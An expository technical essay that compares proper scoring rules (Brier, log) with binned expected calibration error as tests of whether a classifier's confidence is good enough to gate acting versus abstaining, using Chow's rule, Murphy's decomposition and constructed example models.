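# Proper scoring rules and binned calibration error as tests of a classifier's confidence for abstention

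## How a classifier uses confidence to act or abstain, and two ways to score that confidence

Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, lets a classifier decline some cases. A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, such as labeling a scan "diseased" or "healthy". Many classifiers also give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. If the confidence reaches a set threshold, the system acts on the answer. Otherwise it abstains and passes the case to a person or some fallback. This rule is called the gate. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave two examples of its use. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic network with low confidence should hand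 the patient over to a doctor.

Before using a classifier's confidence to decide whether to act or abstain, people need evidence that the confidence is good enough for that purpose. Weather forecasters and statisticians have long used proper scoring rules, of which the Brier score, published in 1950, is the best known. Machine-learning researchers commonly report the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts cases into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. The model that scores best on one measure may not score best on the other, and neither score necessarily identifies the model that costs least to use.

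### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose that a right action costs nothing, a wrong action costs 1, and an abstention costs a fixed amount a between 0 and 1. Let q be the probability that the model's answer to the case in hand is right. Then:

expected cost of acting = q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q

expected cost of abstaining = a

Acting is worthwhile when 1 − q ≤ a, or equivalently when q ≥ 1 − a, which is Chow's rule. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal analysis of the reject option to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. If a human check costs a twentieth as much as an error, then a is 0.05 and the model should act only where it has at least a 95% chance of being right. When q is exactly 1 − a, acting and abstaining cost the same, so the system may do either (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, 2021).

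*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes out the rule for two classes, which is to answer "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 1 − a, answer "negative" if it is below a, and abstain in between. (This needs a to be under one half. The likelier of two classes always has a probability of at least one half, so with a larger a the rule would never abstain.) The same paper points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If a is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because both are above 0.8. A model could misstate almost every probability and still make the right decisions, provided that no misstatement moved a case across a threshold. But even small misstatements near a threshold can make many decisions wrong.

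Real costs seldom come in units of one error. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, restates Chow's rule for benchmarks of language models, with a reward R for each of the three outcomes:

threshold = (R for abstaining − R for a wrong answer) / (R for a right answer − R for a wrong answer)

If a classifier scores 0 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −a for abstaining, it should answer when its confidence is above 1 − a. If it scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the threshold is 0.5, so it should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The four popular benchmarks that Ravikumar examined give credit for right answers and nothing for errors or abstentions. This puts the threshold at zero, so a model should always guess.

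Chow's q is the true probability, which nobody observes, so a deployed gate compares 1 − a with the model's reported confidence p instead. If p equals q on every case, the gate always makes the best possible choice. Otherwise, somebody has to find out how the difference affects the gate's choices. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) write in *Classifier Calibration* that a user can minimise expected cost simply by thresholding the scores of a sufficiently calibrated two-class model. If the model is poorly calibrated, the user has to search for the best threshold on data, and search again whenever the costs or the mix of classes change.

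### What a gate does, and what confidence is like

A trial of the gate on cases with known answers yields three numbers. Coverage is the share of cases on which the model acts. The accepted-case error rate is the share of wrong answers among those cases; the literature calls it selective risk. Gate cost is the average cost per case, with abstentions included:

gate cost = coverage × accepted-case error rate + (1 − coverage) × a

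A system that never acts has a gate cost of a. A gate therefore improves on never acting only if its error rate on the cases it accepts is below a, however many it accepts. Ravikumar gives the same condition in terms of accuracy, saying that a policy beats always abstaining if and only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold.

Lowering the confidence threshold usually increases both coverage and errors. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a classifier and its gate by their risk-coverage curve, which gives the error rate on accepted cases at each level of coverage. The curve is useful to an operator who cannot say how bad an abstention is compared with an error, perhaps because errors harm patients while abstentions use up staff time. The operator can set a maximum error rate on accepted cases and seek the greatest coverage, or set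 a minimum coverage and seek the lowest error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that both of these problems, and Chow's problem with an explicit penalty for abstention, can be solved by acting when the chance of error is below some cut-off and abstaining when it is above. For cases exactly at the cut-off, the system may have to act on a random fraction. The cut-off differs between the problems. If the error rate on accepted cases is limited to 5%, the best gate may well act on cases whose own chance of error is far above 5%, because easy cases pull the average down.

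Those quantities describe the gate at one setting. Two others describe the confidence itself, with no threshold in view. Calibration is agreement between reported probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, as Guo and colleagues put it, 80 should be right. In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if

P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

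Calibration is a property of groups of cases. One wrong answer at 0.8 confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated; judging that takes many answers. Silva Filho and colleagues use the term confidence calibration for the condition above, which concerns only the class with the highest predicted probability. With more than two classes, a much stronger condition requires the whole list of class probabilities to match the frequencies. The gate described here uses only the confidence in the chosen answer, so the weaker condition is the relevant one.

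Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Some authors call it refinement or resolution. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Applied to confidence, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence separates the two no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

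A model can have either property without the other. If it gave every right answer a confidence of 0.6 and every wrong answer 0.5, it would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give an example of the opposite case from meteorology, the climatological forecast. Such a forecast for Seattle's maximum temperature on 4 July might just be a smoothed version of the city's historical record for that date. Climatological forecasts are calibrated by construction, but they often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread probability over a wide range of outcomes.

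### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score came out of an argument over how to grade weather forecasters. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau, complained that the grading schemes of the time tempted forecasters to hedge. It was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the grade than to work out the weather. Brier wanted a grade that would leave the forecaster no reason to state anything but an honest probability, and proposed the squared difference between forecast and outcome. For a classifier's confidence over n cases, in the form now usual, it is

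Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence on case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Brier's original version summed the squares over all categories, rain and no rain alike, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice the modern figure. In the worked example of 1950, ten forecasts earned 0.19 on that scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who put the chance of rain at 0.3 every time would have earned 0.42.

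A penalty has the property Brier wanted, and is called a proper scoring rule, if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea to I. J. Good in 1952 and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. If an answer has a 0.8 chance of being right, reporting 0.8 gives an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.20 and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25. The absolute difference |p − y| is not a proper scoring rule, though it looks just as reasonable. For the same answer, its expected value is 0.32 for a report of 0.8 but only 0.20 for a report of 1.0, so a forecaster would minimize the expected penalty by claiming certainty.

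The other strictly proper rule in wide use is the log score:

log score = −log (probability given to what happened)

The log score for a gate's confidence p is −log p when the answer is right and −log (1 − p) when it is wrong, averaged over the cases. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits it to Good's 1952 paper and notes that meteorologists also call it the ignorance score. It is also a standard loss for training neural networks, where it is called cross-entropy. The log and Brier scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. With natural logarithms, a wrong answer at confidence 0.84 receives a penalty of 1.83 under the log score and 0.71 under the Brier score. At 0.97, the penalties are 3.51 and 0.94. A single wrong answer at confidence 1 makes the log score infinite, while the Brier score cannot exceed 1.

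### Binned calibration error

Both rules score one case at a time and need no bins, but binning is older than either. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table that the American forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920, which sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins by stated probability. Fifteen of the forecasts gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain, and it rained after eight of them, or 53%. A reader can see from such a table where the forecaster's probabilities were too low or too high.

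ECE compresses a table of that kind into a single number. With M bins,

ECE = Σ (share of cases in bin m) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where the sum runs over the bins. The ideal quantity behind the formula is the average gap between p and the true accuracy at confidence p. No finite sample reveals that quantity directly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two cases share the same value. Hence the bins, which lump neighbouring values together.

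The name "expected calibration error" (ECE) dates from 2015, when Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht used the measure in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* to test a method for correcting the probabilities of two-class models. They compared the average predicted probability in each of ten bins with the share of positive outcomes, and reported discrimination separately, by accuracy and AUC. Guo and colleagues made ECE their main measure for neural networks with many classes, applying it to the confidence in the predicted class with bins of equal width. They drew attention to miscalibration by showing that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a small older network on the same images, but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. The older network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. Both papers also define a maximum calibration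 error, which is the largest gap in any bin rather than the average, and Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses.

Brier had already made a binned comparison of this sort in 1950, in a small table of forecast and observed frequencies of rain. He cautioned that a good match between the two is "not sufficient to indicate how useful the forecasts are". One also has to know how often the forecaster uses the extreme categories, where forecasts are generally most useful.

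### Three models at one threshold

A constructed example shows how far the measures can disagree. Three models each answer 90% of cases correctly. An abstention has a loss of 0.05, so under Chow's rule a model acts only when its confidence is at least 0.95. Model A's confidence is 0.90 on every case. Model B's confidence is 0.97 on 60% of cases, where its accuracy is 0.94, and 0.84 on the rest, where its accuracy is also 0.84. Model C's confidence is 0.97 on 60% of cases, where its accuracy is 0.99, and 0.80 on the rest, where its accuracy is 0.765. The figures below are long-run values, without the sampling noise of a finite test. Within each model, each distinct confidence value has its own bin, as it would with ten bins of equal width.

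| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0881 | 0.0786 |
| Log score | 0.325 | 0.319 | 0.259 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Coverage at 0.95 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Accepted-case error rate | no cases accepted | 6% | 1% |
| Gate cost | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.026 |

B's only calibration gap is 0.97 − 0.94 = 0.03, on 60% of cases, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018. Its Brier score is 0.6 × (0.94 × 0.03² + 0.06 × 0.97²) + 0.4 × (0.84 × 0.16² + 0.16 × 0.84²) = 0.0881. Its gate acts on 60% of cases, is wrong on 6% of those, and abstains on the other 40%, so the gate cost is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.056. Over 10,000 cases, B makes 360 errors and 4,000 abstentions, for a total cost of 560. Sending all 10,000 to a person, as A in effect does, has a total cost of 500. C makes 60 errors and 4,000 abstentions, for a total cost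 of 260.

A buyer who chose the classifier with the lowest ECE would take A, which always abstains. A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every case the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The buyer would rank C last, although C's gate has by far the lowest loss. Maximum calibration error puts them in the same order, at 0 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.035 for C. C's gaps are harmless here because neither crosses the threshold. It reports 0.97 where its true accuracy is 0.99, both above the threshold, and 0.80 where its true accuracy is 0.765, both below. B's single gap is smaller than C's larger one, but it crosses the threshold, since B reports 0.97 where its true accuracy is 0.94. The ECE ranking also depends on the bins. If one bin held every report from 0.5 to 1, C's two gaps would nearly cancel and its ECE would fall to 0.002, well below B's 0.018.

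The Brier score does better because it ranks C clearly first. But it also ranks B above A, because it rewards discrimination at every level of confidence, even though B's gate is worse than never acting. The log score and the AUC give the same ranking as the Brier score. B's extra discrimination is useless at this threshold. If B's reports were corrected to 0.94 and 0.84, its gate would never act and its loss would be 0.050, the same as A's.

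Raising the penalty for abstaining to 0.10 lowers the threshold to 0.90. A's gate then has an average penalty of 0.100 whether it acts or abstains, because A's confidence is exactly at the threshold, while B's averages 0.076 and C's 0.046. This ranking matches the Brier ranking, although the models and their scores haven't changed. An operator can also choose badly by setting a ceiling on errors instead of a penalty for abstaining. Under a 5% ceiling on the error rate among accepted cases, C could act on its good 60% of cases and on roughly another 13% drawn at random from the group it gets wrong 23.5% of the time. Coverage would rise to 73% without breaking the ceiling. But with an abstention penalty of 0.05, the gate's average penalty would rise from 0.026 to 0.050, the same as abstaining on every case.

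The three invented models show only that such disagreements are possible, not how often real classifiers behave like B or C, how large the losses are, or whether a better version of either measure would avoid them. The practical question is whether to use a strictly proper score or a binned calibration error to decide that a model's confidence is good enough for it to act alone at a given threshold, or whether neither is enough without a direct test of the gate at that threshold.

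## What is proved about proper scoring rules

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes one line of algebra. As before, q is the true probability that an answer is right and p is the reported confidence. The outcome is 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, so

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The report has no effect on q(1 − q), the penalty that even an honest report incurs because the outcome is uncertain. The other term is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise.

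The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so reporting p = q is the only way to minimize the expected penalty. Unlike the Brier score, the log score gives a larger penalty for the same error near 0 and 1. Reporting 0.55 when the true probability is 0.50 adds 0.005 to the expected log score, while reporting 0.99 when it is 0.94 adds 0.059. Both errors add 0.0025 to the expected Brier score.

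*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that for every smooth proper score, the slope of the expected penalty is (p − q) times a weight w(p) that is never negative, where p is the reported probability and q is the probability the forecaster believes. The weight is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score. The paper also shows that among the powers |p − y|ʳ of the gap between report and outcome, only the square is proper. With the cube, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 would minimize the expected penalty by reporting 0.67.

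There is nevertheless an endless supply of proper scores, and a theorem associated with the statistician Leonard Savage (1971) describes them all. Fix a report p and plot its expected penalty against the true probability q. The plot is a straight line, because the expected penalty is q times the penalty for a right answer plus 1 − q times the penalty for a wrong one. Now plot H(q), the expected penalty of an honest report. If the score is proper, each straight line touches H at q = p and never goes below it, which is possible only if H is concave, like an arch. Conversely, the tangents of any concave curve define a proper score:

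penalty if right = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p)

penalty if wrong = H(p) − pH′(p)

Here H′ is the slope of H. Setting H(p) = p(1 − p) gives (1 − p)² and p², the Brier score. The entropy curve gives the log score. If the graph of H has no straight stretches, the score is strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* traces the result from McCarthy's 1956 version, for finitely many outcomes, to Gneiting and Raftery's complete characterisation, published in 2007.

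These proofs treat the answer as fixed, so they don't cover a model that can also choose which answer to give, and therefore which event is scored. They also establish which of two models should score better only when one reports the true probabilities, which no real model does. The ranking of two imperfect models can depend on the score used. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean forecasts had an infinite log score, against 0.587 for Dublin's, because they had given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. Both scores are strictly proper, so propriety doesn't determine which ranking to trust.

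### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and a formula published by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973 separates them. Sort the cases into groups that share the same confidence. Let pₖ be the confidence in group k, aₖ the accuracy there, sₖ the group's share of all cases, and ā the overall accuracy. Within a group, the same algebra as before gives a mean squared difference of (pₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

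Brier score = Σ sₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ sₖ(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The first sum is the calibration term, which measures the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the discrimination term, which is large when accuracy differs a lot between groups. It has a minus sign because discrimination lowers the penalty. The last term depends only on overall accuracy.

The constructed models A, B and C each answer 90% of cases correctly, so ā(1 − ā) is 0.09 for all of them. A's confidence is always 0.90, B's is either 0.97 or 0.84, and C's is either 0.97 or 0.80.

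| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.00054 | 0.00073 |
| Discrimination term (subtracted) | 0 | 0.00240 | 0.01215 |
| Base-rate term | 0.09000 | 0.09000 | 0.09000 |
| Brier score | 0.09000 | 0.08814 | 0.07858 |

B's accuracy is 0.94 on the 60% of cases where it reports 0.97, and 0.84 on the rest. Its calibration term is therefore 0.6 × 0.03², and its discrimination term is 0.6 × 0.04² + 0.4 × 0.06². ECE measures the same gaps as the calibration term, with absolute values in place of squares, but omits discrimination. It therefore ranks C last, even though C has only slightly larger gaps than B and about five times as much discrimination.

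Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to proper scores in general and proves that a better-informed forecaster does better on the discrimination term. Real confidences rarely repeat exactly, so people have had to bin them, and then the terms depend on the bins and may not add up to the score. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this by replacing the confidences with the frequencies that best fit the outcomes, provided that a higher confidence never gets a lower frequency. The miscalibration is the amount by which this replacement improves the score. The discrimination is the amount by which the replaced forecasts then beat a constant forecast of the base rate.

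For the solar flares, this decomposition explains why the two Brier scores were close. The Korean forecasts had a miscalibration of 0.007 and a discrimination of 0.035, compared with 0.034 and 0.052 for Dublin's. Dublin's forecasts separated flare days from quiet days better, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. With miscalibration removed from both, Dublin's would have scored about 0.159 and the Korean forecasts 0.176, reversing their order. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the correction was fitted to the same outcomes.

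### A proper score is an average over gates

Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper score is a weighted average of decision losses over all thresholds. This theorem links proper scores to the gate. The proofs of propriety and the decomposition do not involve a threshold.

Take a gate with threshold c, so that an abstention costs a = 1 − c and a wrong action costs 1. The ideal would be to act exactly when the answer is right, which costs 0 on right answers and 1 − c on wrong ones. The excess gate cost is whatever the real gate costs beyond that. It arises in two ways:

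- If the answer is right and the gate abstains, the excess is 1 − c.
- If the answer is wrong and the gate acts, the excess is 1 − (1 − c) = c.

Now take one case with confidence p and average the excess evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the answer is right, the gate abstains only at thresholds above p, and the average is

∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

If the answer is wrong, the gate acts at thresholds up to p, and the average is

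∫ from 0 to p of c dc = p²/2

These are half the Brier penalties for a right and a wrong answer, so the Brier score is twice the excess gate cost averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Multiplying the excess by 1/(c(1 − c)) before integrating gives −ln p and −ln(1 − p), the log score. In each case, the multiplier is the weight w from the slope. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the identity for the log score numerically on simulated betting rounds. In one simulated world, both calculations gave a forecasting rule an average shortfall of 0.0891 bits per round.

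Buja and colleagues use this view to give a very short proof of propriety. At threshold c, acting has an expected excess of (1 − q)c and abstaining has q(1 − c), so acting is better whenever q is above c. An honest report leads to the better choice at every threshold, and therefore under every weighting. A report p that differs from q leads to the wrong choice only at the thresholds between p and q. Each wrong choice raises the expected excess by |c − q|. Integrating these increases over those thresholds with a weight of 2 gives (p − q)², the penalty for dishonesty in the first formula.

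Published weights differ because authors scale the costs differently. Buja and colleagues give squared error a weight of 1, dropping a factor of 2, while Dimitriadis and colleagues move the 2 into the cost at each threshold. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2025) sets the cost of a wrong action to 1/(1 − c) and the cost of a needless abstention to 1/c. With those costs, a uniform weight gives the log score and a weight proportional to c(1 − c) gives the Brier score. In units of gate cost, the weights are 2 for the Brier score and 1/(c(1 − c)) for the log score.

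The mathematics is the same, but the choice of units affects what counts as a neutral weighting. Gate cost fixes the penalty for an error at 1, so a high threshold means a small penalty for abstaining. Under Ferrer and Ramos's scaling, the penalty for a needless abstention at a high threshold is about 1, and the penalty for an error is 20 at a threshold of 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Someone who sets a high threshold because errors are catastrophic, rather than because human checks are cheap, has some reason to prefer the log score. Ferrer and Ramos recommend it for high-stakes uses because, they argue, the Brier score gives too little emphasis to extreme thresholds. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log score treats wrongly stating a probability of zero as "an unforgivable sin", a value judgment he found unacceptable.

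### Why the Brier score puts B above A

A plot of the loss at each threshold, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call a Murphy curve, shows whether the choice of weights can change which model scores better. If one model's curve is never above another's, it scores at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which proper score is used. The curves for the Korean and Dublin forecasts cross, with the Dublin forecasts having lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.30 and the Korean forecasts having lower loss above 0.50.

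C's curve is never above A's or B's, and at some thresholds it is below both, so every strictly proper score puts C first. A and B cross:

| Threshold | A's gate | B's gate | Cheaper | Effect on B's Brier score relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.84 | acts on everything | acts on everything | equal | 0 |
| 0.84 to 0.90 | acts on everything | acts on 60% | B | −0.00144 |
| 0.90 to 0.94 | never acts | acts on 60% | B | −0.00096 |
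| 0.94 to 0.97 | never acts | acts on 60% | A | +0.00054 |
| above 0.97 | never acts | never acts | equal | 0 |

The effects add up to −0.00186, the whole difference between 0.08814 and 0.09000. B's advantage between 0.84 and 0.94 is its discrimination term, 0.0024, and its disadvantage between 0.94 and 0.97 is its calibration term, 0.00054. An operator with a threshold of 0.95 is in the band where B is worse. The Brier score weights all bands of the same width equally, so B's gains at thresholds the operator doesn't use outweigh its loss at the operator's threshold.

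As the table also shows, the Brier scores of such different gates are so close because A and B make identical decisions at more than 80% of the thresholds in the average. The log score doesn't correct the ranking either, although it gives a threshold of 0.95 more than twice the weight of one at 0.87.

### Weighting the thresholds in use

The operator can fix this by choosing weights that match the plausible thresholds. Suppose the operator knows only that an abstention costs between 0.03 and 0.07, so the right threshold is between 0.93 and 0.97. Weighting all thresholds in that range equally, and giving the rest no weight, produces an average excess gate cost of 0.045 for A, 0.051 for B and 0.021 for C. This score is proper and ranks B last, as the gate cost at 0.95 does.

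A is ahead only if the band is narrow enough. With the upper end at 0.97, A and B tie when the lower end is 0.91, and B is ahead again when it is any lower. Buja and colleagues propose a smoother version that uses beta distributions, with weights proportional to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). The ratio α/(α + β) sets the centre, and for a given ratio, larger α and β concentrate the weight around it. With α = 19 and β = 1, the centre is 0.95, but the weight spreads far enough below it to put B ahead. With α = 95 and β = 5, the centre is the same but the standard deviation is about 0.02, and A is ahead by about 0.002.

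Buja and colleagues considered training models as well as evaluating them. A simple model, such as a linear one, may be able to separate the cases above a threshold from those below it even if it can't get every probability right. Weighting the score around that threshold makes the fitting procedure favor accuracy there. They expect the gain to be smaller for flexible models, which can improve accuracy in one place without losing as much elsewhere.

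The weights can also represent several uses at once. In *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013), a spike of weight represents one application with known costs, several spikes represent a mixture of applications, and a smooth curve represents a continuous range. A hospital that used the same classifier in three clinics, each with its own cost of referral, could put a spike at each clinic's threshold, sized in proportion to that clinic's share of patients. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) instead holds the cost ratio fixed and averages over changes in the data, such as a disease becoming more or less common than it was in the test set. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) call the weights implicit in the standard scores "pathological" and propose replacing them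 with weights based on beliefs about future decisions.

The AUC does not let the user choose how to weight decision thresholds. Drawing on the work of the statistician David Hand, Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that, for calibrated forecasts, the AUC is also an average of decision losses over thresholds, but its weights depend on the forecasts themselves. Two models compared by AUC are therefore judged under different weights, a dependence Hand called "absurd".

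If the band shrinks to a single threshold, the score becomes the excess gate cost at that threshold. This score is still proper, because an honest report leads to the better choice there. But it isn't strictly proper, because many dishonest reports lead to the same choice. Suppose a developer replaced C's reports of 0.97 with 1 and its reports of 0.80 with 0. At a threshold of 0.95, the gate would act on the same cases as before, and the gate cost would stay at 0.026. The Brier score would rise from 0.079 to 0.312, and the log score would become infinite.

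The altered reports would do harm once the costs changed. If the cost of an abstention rose to 0.30, the threshold would fall to 0.70. The original C would then act on every case, at a gate cost of 0.100, while the altered model would still abstain on 40% of cases, at a gate cost of 0.126. If the cost of an abstention fell to 0.005, the original C would abstain on every case, at a gate cost of 0.005, while the altered model would still act on 60% of cases, at a gate cost of 0.008. A test at a single threshold therefore checks only the decisions made at that threshold, not the probabilities behind them, and has to be repeated whenever the threshold moves.

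Costs are also seldom known exactly, so Buja and colleagues recommend averaging over a range of plausible costs even when only one threshold is in use. The resulting score is strict enough to detect misreporting within the weighted band, but outside it does not penalize misreporting as long as the reported probability stays on the correct side of the band.

### Ferrer and Ramos's case against calibration metrics

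Ferrer and Ramos draw the broadest conclusion from this theory, that calibration metrics should play no part in judging a finished system. Calibration does not measure how much a model has learned from its input. Model A, for example, ignores its input and is perfectly calibrated. Researchers usually try to make up for this by reporting accuracy or AUC next to ECE. But if one system has the lower calibration error and the other the higher accuracy, those two numbers don't determine which system is better, whereas a proper score does.

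They add that miscalibration isn't a good reason to reject a system, since developers can usually repair it by adding a stage that maps the reported probabilities to better ones, then evaluate the new system with a proper score. They see no practical use in reporting a system's calibration if nobody can change the system. In their simulations and benchmark tests, some miscalibrated systems had better proper scores than calibrated ones.

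They also fault ECE for using the absolute distance between confidence and accuracy, which is not a distance that any proper score produces. Take three equal groups of cases with true frequencies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The best single probability for all three is their mean, 0.7, and the average distance to the three frequencies is smallest there for every distance that comes from a proper score. The average absolute distance is smallest at 0.9. So nobody can add a matching discrimination term to ECE to get an overall score, although Murphy did this for the squared gap.

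To make proper scores easier to read, Ferrer and Ramos divide them by the score of a system that always reports the class frequencies in the test data. A result above 1 means that the system is worse than one that ignores the input. The normalised Brier scores of A, B and C are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.87. B is below 1, although its gate at 0.95 has a higher cost than always abstaining. Ferrer and Ramos also describe dividing the gate cost by the cost of the fixed decision with the lowest cost. Here that decision is to abstain every time, at a cost of 0.050, and the results are 1.00, 1.12 and 0.52, which puts B above 1.

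Gneiting and Raftery warn that dividing a proper score by a baseline generally makes it improper, because the baseline changes with the outcomes, although Murphy showed that for the Brier score the gain from hedging disappears as the number of forecasts grows. When the scored event is whether the model's own answer was right, the baseline also depends on the model's accuracy. A Brier score of 0.09 then becomes 0.36 for a model that is right half the time and 1.00 for one that is right 90% of the time, so normalising favours the less accurate model even though the raw scores are equal.

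Ferrer and Ramos do allow calibration metrics a role during development, and for that they recommend what they call calibration loss:

calibration loss = score of the system as it is − score after recalibration

The developer fits the recalibration on data outside the test set, or by cross-validation, and computes both scores as plain averages over the test cases. The resulting estimate of calibration loss is the improvement available from that particular recalibration. If the recalibration is of the wrong kind, the estimated loss will be too small, and if it overfits, the estimate can even be negative. In the long run, with perfect recalibration, B's calibration loss on the Brier score is 0.00054, or 0.6% of its score, and C's is 0.00073, or 0.9%, and both seem too small to be worth a developer's time.

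But the definition works with any proper score, including the gate cost at one threshold, where it gives different results. Correcting B's overconfidence lowers the gate cost from 0.056 to 0.050, so miscalibration caused 11% of it. Correcting C's reports changes no decisions, so its calibration loss at this threshold is zero. Of the calibration measures applied to these models, only this one separates B's harmful gap from C's harmless ones.

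Nixon and colleagues had argued the opposite in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), saying that proper scores don't measure calibration directly. The decomposition supports them. Suppose a Model D reports 0.943 on half its cases and 0.857 on the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. Its Brier score is 0.088, the same as B's to three decimal places. At a threshold of 0.95, D abstains on everything and has a loss of 0.050, against B's 0.056. The Brier score can't distinguish a calibrated model from an overconfident one that compensates with better discrimination. Dimitriadis and colleagues, who favour proper scores for overall comparison, also say that even the full Murphy curve cannot diagnose the form and extent of such faults, and they add a separate plot for calibration.

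Whether the difference matters depends on what the operator can change. Ferrer and Ramos assume a developer who can recalibrate before release and so doesn't need to consider calibration separately. They also accept that if a system is perfectly calibrated, comparing its reports with the cost-based threshold gives the best decisions its output allows. An operator who has bought a fixed model and sets the threshold at 1 − a is relying on that calibration, which neither a good Brier score nor a low ECE establishes. When the costs are known, Ferrer and Ramos advise choosing between systems by their cost at the operating point in use, not by a score that averages over all operating points.

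## What is proved about the reports that calibration error rewards

Unlike the Brier score, ECE is not strictly proper. On unlimited data, an honest forecaster's ECE is zero, the lowest possible value, but many other reports, such as Model A's constant 0.90, can also achieve it. On a finite test set, a false report can have a lower expected ECE than an honest one.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the missing property. A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can do no better, or not much better, in expectation than to report them. The paper also sets two minimum requirements. A measure should be complete, meaning that an accurate forecaster's error becomes negligible as the test grows, and sound, meaning that a systematically wrong forecaster's error does not. Among the existing measures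 examined, ECE and its relatives were complete and sound but far from truthful, whereas proper scores were truthful and sound but not complete. For example, a forecaster who correctly gives every toss of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 however many tosses there are.

### A constant report can beat the truth

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives a simple example. Each case has its own true probability, drawn uniformly from between 1/3 and 2/3, and the test computes ECE without bins, by grouping cases with identical reports. An honest forecaster almost never gives the same report twice, so each group holds one case, and its observed frequency is that case's outcome, 0 or 1. Since every report lies between 1/3 and 2/3, every gap between report and outcome is at least 1/3. The average gap is about 0.48, however large the test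 is. A forecaster who ignores the cases and reports 0.5 every time has one large group, in which the gap is the difference between 0.5 and the share of positive outcomes. That gap is about 0.04 on 100 cases and 0.004 on 10,000.

Even a forecaster who always reports 0.6, and so is miscalibrated, gets a far better ECE (near 0.1) than the honest forecaster. The Brier score ranks the three sensibly, with 0.241 for the honest forecaster, 0.250 for the constant 0.5 and 0.260 for the constant 0.6.

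Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every report with the average report, which makes the forecaster constant, never raises ECE, whatever the outcomes were. The same holds for several smoother measures. For ECE, this is because pooling lets gaps of opposite sign cancel, as Model C's two gaps nearly do in a single wide bin.

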